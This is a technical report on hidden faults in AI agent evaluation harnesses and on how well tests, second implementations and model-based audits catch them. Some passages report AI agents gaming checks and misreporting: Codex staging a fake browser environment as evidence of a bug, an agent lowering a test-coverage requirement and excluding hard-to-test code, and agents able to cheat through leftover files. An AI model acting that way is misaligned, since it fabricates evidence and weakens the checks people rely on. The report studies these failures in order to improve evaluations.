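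In TAU-bench Airline, one of HAL's benchmarks, an agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine models in two scaffolds (the software that lets a model act as an agent): Tool-Calling, which was written for this benchmark, and Generalist, which is general-purpose. In the published results, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling on the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. A reader could conclude that a general-purpose agent is much worse at specialised work.

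The benchmark scores a conversation only if the agent ends it with a tool, such as a transfer to a human employee, or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist often sent a closing message and exited without using such a tool, and the customer usually didn't reply with the stop signal. Without either ending, the scorer never checked the database, and the harness stored a zero. Liu found that the scorer ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of Generalist's.

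Liu then replayed the agents' actions and applied the benchmark's own rule to the runs that the scorer had missed. Generalist's pass rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the overall gap closed:

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all runs scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | 10% | 24% |
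| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |

The Tool-Calling figures also include Liu's rescoring, which changed them by at most 2.5 points. Each Generalist figure comes from only 40 to 82 runs, so the small gaps that remain could be due to chance.

Most of the increase in Generalist's pass rate comes from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database. The benchmark passes these tasks if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent can pass them without helping the customer. The comparison with Tool-Calling is still fair because Tool-Calling benefited from the same rule. The tasks that require a change to the database are better evidence that Generalist solved more tasks than its score suggested. Its pass rate on them rose from 28% to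 33% because 23 runs that made the required change had been scored zero.

The benchmark itself can be invalid even when every run is scored. According to HAL's newer page for the benchmark, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, such as incorrect answer keys.

The company's harness could have the same fault. Suppose it marks a run as finished only if the system calls the `close_ticket` function, and B often ends the conversation with a goodbye instead. The harness would then store some of B's good conversations as crashes, and the annotators would never see them.

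### Costs counted twice

HAL also reports what each run cost. Its harness uses a tracing library that stores every operation as a span, a log entry that can contain other spans. A single request to a model can pass through two layers of software, which creates an outer and an inner span with the same response and token count. HAL added up all the spans, so it counted these requests twice.

Of 134 runs with logs, 70 had exactly double the correct token count and 46 had the correct one. Whether the count was doubled depended on the scaffold and the model's provider. Because the doubling was uneven, it distorts cost comparisons by making some systems look more expensive relative to others.

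HAL's leaderboard page *TAU-bench Airline* listed a run of Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning at $149.98, but the run had cost $74.99. The code for the cost column counted duplicate calls, which HAL's developers had removed when they prepared transcripts for their own analysis. The wrong figure didn't stand out because the page's four results for Claude Opus 4.1 in March 2026 had costs between $69.78 and $180.49.

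### The scorer's actions in the agent's trace

To check a run, TAU-bench saves the final state of the database, resets it, carries out the reference solution and compares the two results. It uses the same function for the reference solution as for the agent's actions, and that function also writes the trace. In simplified form:

```python
def step(self, action):
    self.actions.append(action)        # the stored trace
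    return self.run_tool(action)

def calculate_reward(self):
    agent_result = self.database_state()
    self.reset_database()
    for action in self.reference_actions:
        self.step(action)              # also enters the trace
    return agent_result == self.database_state()
```

The score is correct, but the trace now contains actions that the agent never took. Liu found such actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, but the trace contained the complete reference solution.

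This would be especially harmful if people labelled the traces. An annotator would pass such a record because it shows the system issuing the right refund, and the second annotator would probably do the same.

The scorer's extra actions are usually at the end of the trace, but they are in the middle if the agent transferred the customer to a human, because HAL's harness then added the closing message after the scorer had run. This makes them harder to remove afterwards. Liu's audit of silent failures at first missed this and silently misclassified 73 Generalist runs as unscored. Liu corrected the figures on 2 November 2026.

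### Scoring old runs with new code

After correcting a scorer, developers can apply it to stored traces instead of paying for new runs. τ²-bench has a command for this. Liu ran it on public files with several versions of the benchmark and got three quite different outcomes.

When the developers corrected the scorer for the banking tasks, they announced the change and warned that old and new scores weren't comparable. The correction moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

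They also revised the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks, but listed these fixes without such a warning. When Liu rescored four older files, 77 of 800 results changed, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking. Anyone who compared a rescored file with an old one would have been comparing results scored by different criteria.

For the telecom tasks, the command itself had a fault. It recognises runs recorded in "solo mode", which need a different set of tools, by looking for one agent name, but four files came from a closely related agent with a different name. The command rebuilt their test environment without the customer-side tools, so every replayed call to one of those tools returned "not found". It printed a warning for each call, continued, and reported scores 59 to 82 points lower than before, including one that fell from 99% to 17%. A file from the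 agent with the expected name kept its original score, which suggests that the name check caused the drops.

A person watching the command run could have noticed the warnings, but a script or coding agent that collected only the final scores would have missed them.

### What the maintainers corrected

Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. On 7 October, a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three, and HAL added notices to the leaderboard. The notices warn that some costs are too high, that Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound, and that users should remove the reference actions before analysing the traces.

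The published numbers had not changed by 3 November. HAL had not recalculated the costs or corrected the stored traces. The developers of TAU-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's reports, and a volunteer's fix for the telecom fault was still waiting for approval. Anyone who had downloaded the traces before the notices appeared would have had no warning. Liu therefore suggests storing a list of known errors and corrections with the data, in a format that programs can read.

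Liu does not attribute any of these errors to coding agents. They occurred in carefully maintained tools, and HAL's developers include researchers who had called for more rigorous agent evaluation. As with the faulty published benchmarks, a similar error in an agent-built harness would therefore be weak evidence against coding agents. Two leaderboards are too few to estimate an error rate. Liu expects similar errors in other evaluations because they combine the same kinds of parts, but this prediction, while plausible, is untested.

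### Four checks on the harness

Each of Liu's four proposed checks would expose one of these errors:

| Check | Error it would expose | What a reader would see |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the graded fraction | Generalist's missing scores | "30%, graded 51%" |
| Add up costs from the outermost spans only, and publish the ratio of the two totals | Doubled costs | A ratio of exactly 2 |
| Store who produced each action | The scorer's actions in the trace | Actions labelled as the scorer's |
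| Name the scorer version and publish the changes after rescoring | Shifts and faults from regrading | A list of results that changed |

Terminal-Bench already does part of the last check. When Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which fixed 28 of the 89 tasks, it published average scores for both versions. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1%. Liu goes further, recommending that a regrading command stop if too many replayed actions return different results from the original run. That rule would have stopped the telecom rescoring before it produced a score.

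The graded fraction wouldn't have revealed the telecom fault, because the scorer ran on every file. It also misses empty responses if the scorer runs on the untouched project. To catch those, the harness has to count the model's non-empty replies. Liu estimates that each check takes only a few lines of code, so asking the coding agent for all of them adds little work.

In the company's case, the annotators do the scoring, so the labelling instructions take the place of the scorer version. The record for B's crashed run could then include:

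```json
{"trace_id": "B-017", "ended_by": "server_error", "model_replies": 0, "labelled": false, "instructions_version": 2}
```

If the company later decides to count a refund after the deadline as a failure, it can use the version number to find the traces that annotators labelled under the old rule.

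## What tests catch and miss

The company can ask its coding agent to test the interface, the harness and the script. A report that every test passes is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same agent chose what to test and which results to expect. If it misread the request, the tests can repeat the mistake. The studies that measure this cover ordinary software and data pipelines, not agent-written tests for evaluation tools.

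### Tests that share the agent's misreading

Suppose the agent takes "pass rate" to mean passes divided by labels. It writes a script that drops B's crashed runs and then tests it like this:

```python
labels = ["pass"] * 112 + ["fail"] * 68 + [None] * 20
assert round(pass_rate(labels), 3) == 0.622
```

The test data include the 20 missing labels, but the test still passes because the expected value comes from the same misreading as the code.

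In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models write about 101,000 tests for 318 Java methods, working separately from a faulty and a corrected version of each method. One method compares two pieces of text and should return "true" if they contain the same characters. The faulty version returned "false" when Java stored the two texts as different types. A model that saw the corrected version wrote a test expecting "true", but when it saw the faulty version it wrote a test expecting "false", which would fail once someone fixed the method.

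Developers often judge tests by their coverage, the share of the code that runs during testing. When the models worked from faulty code, coverage was only weakly related to whether the tests exposed the fault. The same problem applies to the company's test, which can run every line of `pass_rate` and still check for the wrong number.

### Test data without the awkward cases

An agent can also understand a request correctly but leave part of it untested. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to build three small web services from written specifications and to test its own work. The finished services were correct in all 15 runs. Sion and April then ran the agent's tests on 46 versions of the services, each with one small error added deliberately. The tests detected 85% of the errors on average.

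The missed faults involved details that the agent had programmed correctly but never tested. In one payment service, for example, clients send a key with each payment so that a repeated request doesn't create a second charge. The key has to belong to the user rather than to one login session. In all five runs, the agent's tests missed a fault that tied the key to the session, because no test logged in again before repeating a payment. Such a gap can cause harm only when somebody changes the code, which evaluators often ask agents to do.

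Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, collected silent failures from agents that repair or write security-sensitive Python code. They gave 150 tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o-mini, and obtained 1,030 usable traces. A security scanner and a risk score flagged 252 results that had passed the available functional checks, and manual review confirmed 170 as silent failures. They fall into three categories:

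| Category | Cases | What the agent did | A similar fault in the company's script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 82 (48%) | Left out a necessary protection, often by keeping a dangerous function call | Has no rule for crashed runs |
| Introduction | 52 (31%) | Added a weakness that the original code didn't have | Removes repeated labels but also deletes an annotator's corrections |
| Inadequacy | 36 (21%) | Added a protection that an attacker can get around | Handles runs marked "crashed" but not runs marked "timeout" |

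In one case, an agent had to fix code that put outside input into a system command. It added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless input. In the multi-agent frameworks, the reviewing agents rarely noticed such problems.

The 170 cases are about 17% of the traces, but this isn't a general failure rate, because Bai and colleagues chose many of the tasks to find more examples of particular failures, and GPT-4o-mini is far weaker than current models. Some of the functional checks also weren't tests the agent had written. The same mechanism still applies to evaluation scripts, where a sample of ordinary finished traces is equivalent to harmless input.

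### Tests that go around a component

Tests often replace a slow or inconvenient part of a program with a simpler substitute. This makes the tests faster, but they can no longer find faults in the replaced part or in its connection to the rest of the program.

*Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Christopher Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a music app for which Claude Code had written 154 browser tests. Users of the app search for an album, write a review and submit it as a post, but no test went through these steps. Eleven tests checked that the pages for posts appeared. The tests for likes and bookmarks needed existing posts, so they called a helper function that sent a post straight to the server without using the form.

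Meiklejohn had told the agent in bold type to write a test for every new behaviour that users would see. The agent then added 113 tests for features such as tournaments and badges. Because posting already existed, the agent did not return to it in any later session. When Meiklejohn finally measured coverage, the tests reached 42% of the server's request-handling code, and 263 functions had never run.

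An agent could test an annotation interface the same way, by writing labels directly to the label file and checking that the progress bar moves. These tests would pass even if clicking the "pass" button saved the label under the wrong trace.

A substitute can also produce false evidence. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu recalls asking Codex which change had introduced a bug in a user interface. Codex made a video in which the feature worked before a certain change and failed after it. Luu repeated the steps by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to stage the failure. This happened in 2025 with an older model, but a test of the interface should still start the same program that the annotators will use.

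### Known answers and real clicks

The hand count for a known-answer test takes a few minutes. Deciding what the result should be is harder, because somebody has to choose a rule for crashes, repeated labels and disagreements. If the agent supplies the expected number, the test only confirms that the code does what the agent intended.

To test the interface, a program such as Playwright, which Meiklejohn's tests used, can operate a real browser. It should:

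1. open the annotation page and label several traces, using both "pass" and "fail"
2. change one label and mark a passage that comes after an emoji
3. reload the page and export the labels
4. compare the exported file with a list of what it clicked, by trace identifier
5. run the evaluation script on the export

The labels a test enters must differ from one another, because a test that enters "pass" for every trace can't detect when two labels have been swapped. The test should also move on before the server replies at least once, since some saving errors occur only then.

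### Invariants and random inputs

The company can also check invariants, the conditions that any correct result must meet. In the code below, `evaluate` returns the counts for each system, and `sample(frac=1)` puts a table's rows in random order:

```python
def check(traces, labels):
    report = evaluate(traces, labels)
    mixed = evaluate(traces.sample(frac=1), labels.sample(frac=1))
    assert report == mixed

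    for system, r in report.items():
        expected = (traces["system"] == system).sum()
        assert r["passes"] + r["fails"] + r["unlabelled"] == expected
        assert r["pass_rate"] == r["passes"] / expected
```

Shuffling the rows exposes scripts that pair labels with traces by row number, as well as scripts that keep the last row for each repeated label because they assume the file is in time order. The final two lines enforce the company's rule that crashes count as failures. A person has to write that rule into the test.

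Perfect answers should score 100% and empty answers 0%. The empty-answer check would have drawn attention to the airline tasks that agents could pass by leaving the database unchanged. The perfect-answer check needs some care with the company's script, because 20 of B's runs crashed. Even if every finished trace is labelled "pass", B should score 90%. A script that drops the crashed runs reports 100%, which a tester who has forgotten the crashes could mistake for the correct score.

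Random-input testing, also called fuzzing, generates many inputs and checks that the program's invariants hold for each one. Luu spent a decade at a chip company where about 1,000 machines constantly generated and ran tests, and engineers wrote almost none by hand. Luu reports that a fuzzer written by a model finds real, often serious bugs in most projects within minutes, and produces fewer false alarms than asking a model to look for bugs.

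However, Luu finds that these fuzzers miss basic cases that a person would cover even in a hastily written fuzzer. Models are poor at deciding how to vary the inputs and which variations to combine, so a person has to direct them. This is one engineer's experience rather than a measurement, though Luu describes similar results from several other developers.

Random testing easily misses rare faults, so the choice of inputs matters. A fault that affects 400 in a million inputs gets past 200 random tests 92% of the time (0.9996²⁰⁰). For the company, a useful generator would make about one run in ten crash, repeat some labels, put emoji in some messages and end conversations in different ways. It would often combine several of these in the same file.

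### Deliberately inserted faults

The company can insert a fault to find out whether the tests would detect it. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) describes mutation testing, in which a tool makes small changes to a program and runs the tests on each changed copy, called a mutant. The tests "kill" a mutant if their output differs from their output on the original program, and the mutation score is the share of mutants they kill. For example, the company could change the script's left join to an inner join. If every test still passes, none of them checks what happens to crashed runs.

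Models are good at finding such gaps when they can see the tests. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele and Saad (2026) gave a model a programming problem, a correct solution and the existing tests, and asked for a faulty version that would pass them. On two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, 88% and 79% of the attempts respectively passed the existing tests but failed a more thorough set. An evaluator could similarly ask a model to change a script so that it reports a wrong pass rate but still passes all its tests.

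Rewording the request for tests seems to help much less. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) compared four prompts across ten model configurations and found that no prompt was best overall. The choice of model affected mutation scores 3.9 times as much as the choice of prompt, but still explained only about 2% of the variation in those scores.

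Mutation testing, which inserts faults into a program to see whether its tests catch them, measures the quality of the tests, not the correctness of the script. The tests must first pass on the original program, so if the original wrongly drops crashed runs and the tests check for that result, the mutation score can still be excellent.

### A second implementation

The company could also have another agent write a second script and compare the results. This works only if the second script doesn't repeat the first one's mistake.

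*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a failure of this check in a project that compared two public catalogues of satellites and other objects in orbit. People had written two programs that calculated the same seven counts with different technology. The programs agreed on all seven, but three were wrong. Both programs reported that the catalogues disagreed about whether 932 objects were still in orbit, when the best later estimate was 220. Both used the same list of codes for objects that were gone and treated every other code as "still in orbit". One of those other codes meant that a spacecraft had docked with another, and it might well have landed since.

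Rovai then showed the faulty code to three Claude models and asked for another way to calculate the 932. In some trials, Rovai asked for an "independent" check, prohibited shared code, or included the catalogue's definitions of its codes. Of the 75 resulting programs, 72 returned 932, including 29 of the 30 written with the definitions. Many of them looked independent because they used new names and cited the documentation in comments. Only one would have exposed the error, because it stopped and listed the codes that nobody had classified.

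Agents do better when they work from a specification and never see the first program, though their mistakes still overlap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), coding agents wrote a missile-launch decision program from a specification used in a famous 1986 experiment. After an initial screening, the researchers ran the remaining 48 versions on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake, made by many versions, was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

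We can also use Ron and colleagues' figures to estimate roughly how often a comparison would help. Of the 48 versions, 21 failed at least once. One of these 21 and another version picked at random fail on exactly the same inputs about a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters, comparing the two over the million inputs would reveal a disagreement. This is much better than Rovai's result, but it depends on a detailed specification and a huge number of inputs. The company's one-sentence request would leave more room for a shared misreading.

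Using different models should reduce the overlap in failures. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), twelve models attempted 224 programming problems. Combining five programs from different models by majority vote raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, or 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Combining five programs from the same model achieved less than 30% of the expected gain.

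### Five faults against five tests

The table compares these tests on five faults from the running example. The known-answer test uses ten finished traces in plain English, each with one label. The second script reads the same stored files as the first. The table has no column for inserted faults because each row is already a fault that an evaluator could insert. Nobody has run this comparison, so the results are inferred from how each fault works.

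| Fault | Known-answer test | Labels entered in a browser | Invariants | Random inputs | Second script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label saved under the wrong identifier | Misses | Catches | Miss | Catch if the test operates the page | Misses |
| Shifted text offsets | Misses | Catches if an emoji comes before the passage | Catch if the page also saves the selected words | Catch if the messages contain emoji | Catches if only one script converts the offsets |
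| Missing labels dropped | Misses | Misses | Catch | Catch if some runs crash | Catches if the specification has a rule for crashes |
| Duplicated rows | Misses | Catches if the test changes a label | Catch | Catch if some labels repeat | Catches if only one script removes repeats |
| Runs never scored | Misses | Misses | Catch if they include the graded fraction | Catch if conversations end in different ways | Misses |

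**Wrong identifier.** When the labelling page saves a label under the wrong trace's identifier, the known-answer test misses the error because it supplies its own label file and never runs the page. The second script misses it because it reads the same wrong labels as the first. The invariants hold because the number of labels is correct, although they would catch a label that overwrote another. Only a test that clicks the page's buttons can check whether each label is attached to the right trace.

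The known-answer sample has no emoji, so it doesn't reveal shifted offsets. The test also needs to compare the words the script extracts with the words selected on the page. Two Python scripts will probably make the same mistake unless the specification explains how the browser counts characters.

A script can calculate the pass rate incorrectly by dividing by the number of labels instead of the number of runs, which leaves out crashed runs because they have no label. The known-answer sample misses this fault because it has no crashed runs. If six of its ten traces pass, the result is 60% with either denominator. The browser test also misses it because crashed runs never reach the page. The invariants catch it by comparing the denominator with the number of runs. Checking only that the joined table still has 200 rows isn't enough, because the mean can still leave out the empty labels.

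The known-answer sample misses **duplicated rows** because each of its traces has only one label, so the join has nothing to duplicate. The invariants catch the fault because A has 230 rows instead of 200. The browser test gives a trace a second label when it changes the first, so it can expose the fault if it then runs the script on the exported file. A second script that kept only the latest label for each trace would give a different result from the first script.

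Suppose the harness records a conversation as crashed, and so never scores it, because B said goodbye without calling `close_ticket`. The page, both scripts and the known-answer test can't catch this mistake because they all come after it. The totals still add up to 200, so the only sign of a problem is the fraction of conversations that were graded. To catch the mistake, a random test has to run the harness itself on simulated conversations, including some that end without the function call.

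The known-answer test does badly here because of its sample, which is easy to improve. The company could add two crashed runs and enter the label of one passing trace twice. The correct pass rate would then be 6 of 12, or 50%. A script that drops the crashes would report 60%, one that counts the repeated label would report 54% (7 of 13), and one that does both would report 64%. A script that swaps "pass" and "fail" would report 33%, but if five of the ten finished traces had passed, the swap would not change the result. Putting an emoji before a marked passage would also test the offsets, if the test checks the extracted words. The test would still miss faults in the page and the harness.

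### When testing is cheap

The case for agents is that few evaluators would write all these tests by hand. Luu argues that agents make it much easier to do any given amount of testing, even though the tests they write by default are poor. Despite the missing test, Meiklejohn says the 154 tests are useful and catch real errors. David MacIver reports in *How I've been using Claude Code* that every project built with the agent has had far better supporting tools than almost any earlier project.

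MacIver's team still reviews the tests at least as thoroughly as the code. It requires tests to cover 100% of the code, but on one project the agent lowered the required figure to 30%. The team then added a script that prevents the number of untested lines from rising, and told the agent not to change it without permission. MacIver says this works most of the time, though the agent still tries to exclude code that is hard to test.

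One improvement that takes little compute is to have a new agent write tests without seeing the first agent's conversation or tests. Sion and April tried this using the same model for both agents. The new agent wrote one set of tests from the specification alone and another after reading the code. Together, the two sets detected 95% of the inserted faults, compared with 85% for the first agent's tests. Writing them took about 126,000 tokens per service. The gain came from two of the three services. On the third, both agents' tests missed the same fault.

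Most of the extra detection came from tests that the new agent wrote before it saw the code. In 91% of runs, it also listed unclear points in the specification at that stage. For the company, the list might include how to count a crash.

GPT-5.5, a testing agent from another provider, detected only 85%. Sion and April compared just one pair of models, so this result may reflect weaker tests from GPT-5.5 for these services rather than contradict Nogueira and colleagues' finding that mixing models helps. A fresh start with a strong model is a reasonable first choice.

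More tests also mean more software that can be wrong. Sion and April's own harness called every test function without arguments, so any test that needed them failed on every program, including the correct reference version. This mistake accounted for 282 of the 323 tests they had counted as invalid. The agent that had built one of the services exposed it by refusing to change its code and explaining that the test functions were missing their arguments. Sion and April conclude that a harness should reject tests it can't run instead of reporting them as failures.

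## What code review and benchmark audits catch and miss

Tests only cover the cases somebody thought of. A reviewer can notice an untested case, such as a run without a label, but only if the material under review shows it. The problems a review catches therefore depend on whether the reviewer is a person or a model, and on whether the reviewer reads only the code or also the actual records, labels and traces.

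The largest body of evidence comes from audits of published benchmarks. These are evaluation tools, but it is mostly unknown whether agents wrote them. The measurements of how well reviewers check agent-written code come from ordinary programming.

### What a reader can see

A person who reads the company's script knows what the company wants to find out, so they can object that a crash is a failure from the customer's point of view, even if this isn't written in any file. But people skim, and they may miss the error because a line that averages a column looks harmless.

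A model can read every file in minutes and compare small details across them, but it has no access to company intentions that nobody has written down.

The records add facts that the code doesn't contain. Here is what each source of information would reveal about the five faults from the comparison of tests. These entries are again inferred from how the faults work:

| Fault | What the code shows | What the records show |
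|---|---|---|
| Label saved under the wrong identifier | The page reads the identifier after it may have changed | A label that makes no sense for its trace |
| Shifted text offsets | An ordinary line that cuts out part of a text | A marked passage that starts in the middle of a word |
| Missing labels dropped | An ordinary average | 400 traces but only 380 labels |
| Duplicated rows | An ordinary join | The same trace identifier on two lines of the label file |
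| Runs never scored | A rule that a finished run must call `close_ticket` | "Crashed" conversations that end with a polite goodbye |

Reviewing one component at a time is a poor way to find most of these faults. Separate reviewers of the harness, the interface and the script could each correctly approve their part and still miss the dropped crashes, because nobody asked them to check that every run has a label.

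A simple remedy is to follow one record through the whole process. For trace B-017, the reviewer would see that the harness stored a crash, the interface didn't display it, the label file has no row for it, and the average doesn't include it. This check takes a few minutes and exposes an error that three careful reviews could miss.

### BenchGuard

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, built an auditor called BenchGuard to find contradictions between the parts of a benchmark. For each task, it gives a language model the instruction, the reference solution, the evaluation script and the description of the environment. The model then works through six steps in a single request:

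1. Work out which output the instruction asks for.
2. Trace the reference solution line by line and compare it with the instruction.
3. Check that the evaluation script measures what the instruction asks for.
4. Look for missing or contradictory requirements.
5. Look for problems in the environment, such as wrong file paths.
6. Merge findings that a single fix would resolve, and separate those that need different fixes.

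BenchGuard uses a conventional program to run some fixed checks alongside the model. Every finding must cite the relevant file and lines and include a severity and a confidence score. BenchGuard drops findings with a confidence below 0.3, but the score is the model's own uncalibrated estimate.

The findings fall into four categories with 14 subcategories:

| Category | Subcategories | Example |
|---|---|---|
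| Reference solution | 3 | Calculates the wrong rate of deforestation |
| Evaluation script | 5 | Looks for drug names when the instruction asks for SMILES, a chemical notation |
| Instruction | 3 | Names a different input file from the one the reference solution reads |
| Environment | 3 | Lacks a package that the task needs |

The drug example comes from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks. The instruction and the script are both reasonable, but an agent that follows the instruction fails. Although the benchmark's creators and nine subject experts had reviewed the tasks in several rounds, BenchGuard found 12 defects that the creators confirmed, including some that made a task impossible to solve.

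Tu and colleagues attribute such mistakes to people's difficulty noticing their own assumptions. Someone who has written a solution that reads one file no longer notices that the instruction names a different one. An evaluator who has spent a day working with a coding agent may have the same problem.

On this benchmark, auditors did better when they could see programs that agents had written for the tasks. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each correctly identified the exact defect in ten of 12 cases, up from seven without the programs. When a sensible program gets a failing score, the scorer may be too strict, which is hard to see from the scorer's code.

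### How many of BenchGuard's findings were useful

We can't use the 12 defects to estimate how many defects BenchGuard misses, because BenchGuard was used to find them. BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, provides a fairer test. Independent experts had re-examined 50 of its tasks and revised 17, and Tu and colleagues divided these revisions into 24 separate issues.

The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13 of the 24 issues exactly. Combined, the five models identified 20 exactly, or 23 including partial matches. Another model judged which findings matched which issues. With two other judges, the combined exact count was 19 and 17 instead of 20.

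The experts also missed a problem that all five models reported. In one task, the reference solution removes two samples, KL3 and WL3, that the instruction never mentions. This removal closely resembles a script that drops B's crashed runs, so the result is encouraging evidence that a model can detect such a rule when it has both the instruction and the code.

The price of using five models is a long list of findings. They produced 383 for the 50 tasks, and 272 of these didn't match any expert revision even partially. Tu and colleagues sorted the 272 by hand:

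| Type of unmatched finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaint about scoring without demonstrated harm | 112 |
| Objection to a defensible scientific choice | 48 |
| Request for information that the environment already provides | 44 |
| Valid but unimportant clarification | 44 |
| Contradiction that could change an answer | 24 |

The last 24 findings come from only five tasks, because several models reported the same problems. One of these problems was a scorer that removes minus signs before comparing numbers. The remaining 248 findings, about 65% of the total, gave the reviewers little to fix. But sorting the list took less than an hour because each finding pointed to specific evidence.

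Tu and colleagues also audited 200 tasks from ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild programs, and reported 114 possible defects in 45 of them. The maintainers confirmed only some of these and were still examining the rest.

### Auto Benchmark Audit

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to 168 benchmarks. Their Auto Benchmark Audit needs only a benchmark's name and address. One agent downloads the files and writes a program that lists where each task's instruction, answer and scoring code are. A separate auditor agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, then opens these files and looks for faults.

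The auditor imagines giving the instruction to five competent developers who can't see the tests. If the tests would reject most of their solutions, the task has a fault. Difficulty alone is not a fault. A fault is minor if a specialist could work around it with some effort, and major if the task leaves out essential information or is scored unfairly.

The findings concern the instruction, the environment or the evaluation. In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent must set up an old version of Windows that accepts keyboard input from a program. Several setups would satisfy the instruction, but the test accepts only a connection at one file path, which the instruction doesn't mention.

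In one task from another benchmark, Toolathlon, the agent must name three researchers who fit a certain profile. The scorer checks for only two common names and ignores the third line of the answer, so the wrong people with the same names would pass.

The auditor read the task definitions without any traces and reported a major fault in 8,819 of 34,285 tasks (25.7%). It reported only minor faults in another 15.1%. The share with major faults ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment, where scoring more often depends on complicated judgements.

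These figures are the auditor's opinions, and they may count one problem many times. In BenchmarkCards, for instance, the auditor reported major faults in 197 of the 200 tasks it examined. With a rate that high, probably either the tasks share a fault or the auditor repeated the same misunderstanding.

Reviewers checked a sample of the findings by hand:

| Findings checked | Number | Confirmed exactly | Confirmed at least partly |
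|---|---|---|---|
| Major faults, found without traces | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor faults, found without traces | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major faults in SWE-bench Verified, found with traces | 25 | 92% | 96% |

The paper reports 56 major findings for the first row in its main text but 54 in an appendix. Between 9 and 27% of these findings were false alarms, depending on whether partial matches count. The sample comes from 12 well-known benchmarks, so the confirmation rate may differ for the other 156.

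Wang and colleagues checked what the auditor misses by comparing its findings with corrections that Terminal-Bench's maintainers had made independently. These corrections fixed 21 issues of the kind the auditor looks for. With access to traces, the auditor found 14 exactly and three partially. The four it missed included leftover installation files that allowed agents to cheat and a scorer that couldn't load some valid models.

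The auditor also reported major faults in seven Terminal-Bench tasks that the corrections hadn't touched. Reviewers confirmed eight of its 11 findings on those tasks exactly and one partially.

### Reading definitions or traces

Across eight benchmarks, the auditor reported major faults in more tasks when it could read traces from agents' attempts. On average, the audit without traces had marked only 53% of these faults as major. Traces reveal problems that appear when the software runs, such as an environment that has changed since the task was written. They can also bias an auditor, because they show which tasks the agents failed, and it may search those tasks harder for faults that would excuse the failures. Wang and colleagues found that the auditor also reported faults in many tasks that agents had passed, which makes this bias less of a concern but doesn't rule it out.

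The two auditors performed similarly where Wang and colleagues could compare them:

| | BenchGuard | Auto Benchmark Audit |
|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | All the material for a task in one request | File locations and tools to open the files |
| BIXBench issues found exactly by Opus 4.6 | 13 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| ScienceAgentBench defects found exactly by Opus 4.6 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
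| Cost per task | $0.12 with Opus 4.6, $0.29 with five models | About $0.60 with Opus 4.7 |

The costs come from different benchmarks and models, so they are only a rough guide. Either audit is cheap compared with the cost of human labelling.

Even if an audit finds no major faults in any task, the software around the tasks may still be faulty. Auto Benchmark Audit reported no major faults in τ²-bench's 114 telecom tasks. But when Liu rescored old runs, a command outside the task definitions made telecom scores collapse, and an audit of those definitions couldn't be expected to find it.

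Neither tool is designed for an evaluation like the company's. BenchGuard excludes open-ended conversations, and Wang and colleagues excluded benchmarks with subjective scoring. The company could still use the same method by giving a model the original request, the labelling instructions, all the code and a sample of records, and asking it where they contradict one another. The results would probably be worse, because the company has no reference solution for the model to compare with.

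### Findings and detection rates

A long list of findings can make an audit look thorough, but two different rates determine how useful it is:

precision = real defects reported / all findings

detection rate = real defects reported / all real defects

Suppose an audit reports 100 separate findings and 73 are real, so its precision is 73%. If the software has 80 defects, the audit has found 91% of them, and if it has 730, the audit has found 10%. Checking the findings by hand can't distinguish these cases, because it doesn't show how many defects the audit missed.

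An evaluator can measure a reviewer's detection rate by inserting known faults before the review, as in mutation testing. The rate applies only to the kinds of fault inserted, so an evaluator who inserts only wrong column names learns little about whether the reviewer would notice that a tool drops crashed runs.

The overlap between two independent reviewers gives another estimate. If they find n₁ and n₂ defects, with m in common, the total is roughly:

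N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose a person finds eight real defects in the company's tools, a model finds six, and four are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 defects (8 × 6 / 4), of which they have found ten. This is probably too low, because both reviewers tend to find the obvious defects and miss the subtle ones. Using two copies of the same model would make the estimate even worse, since they tend to overlook the same things.

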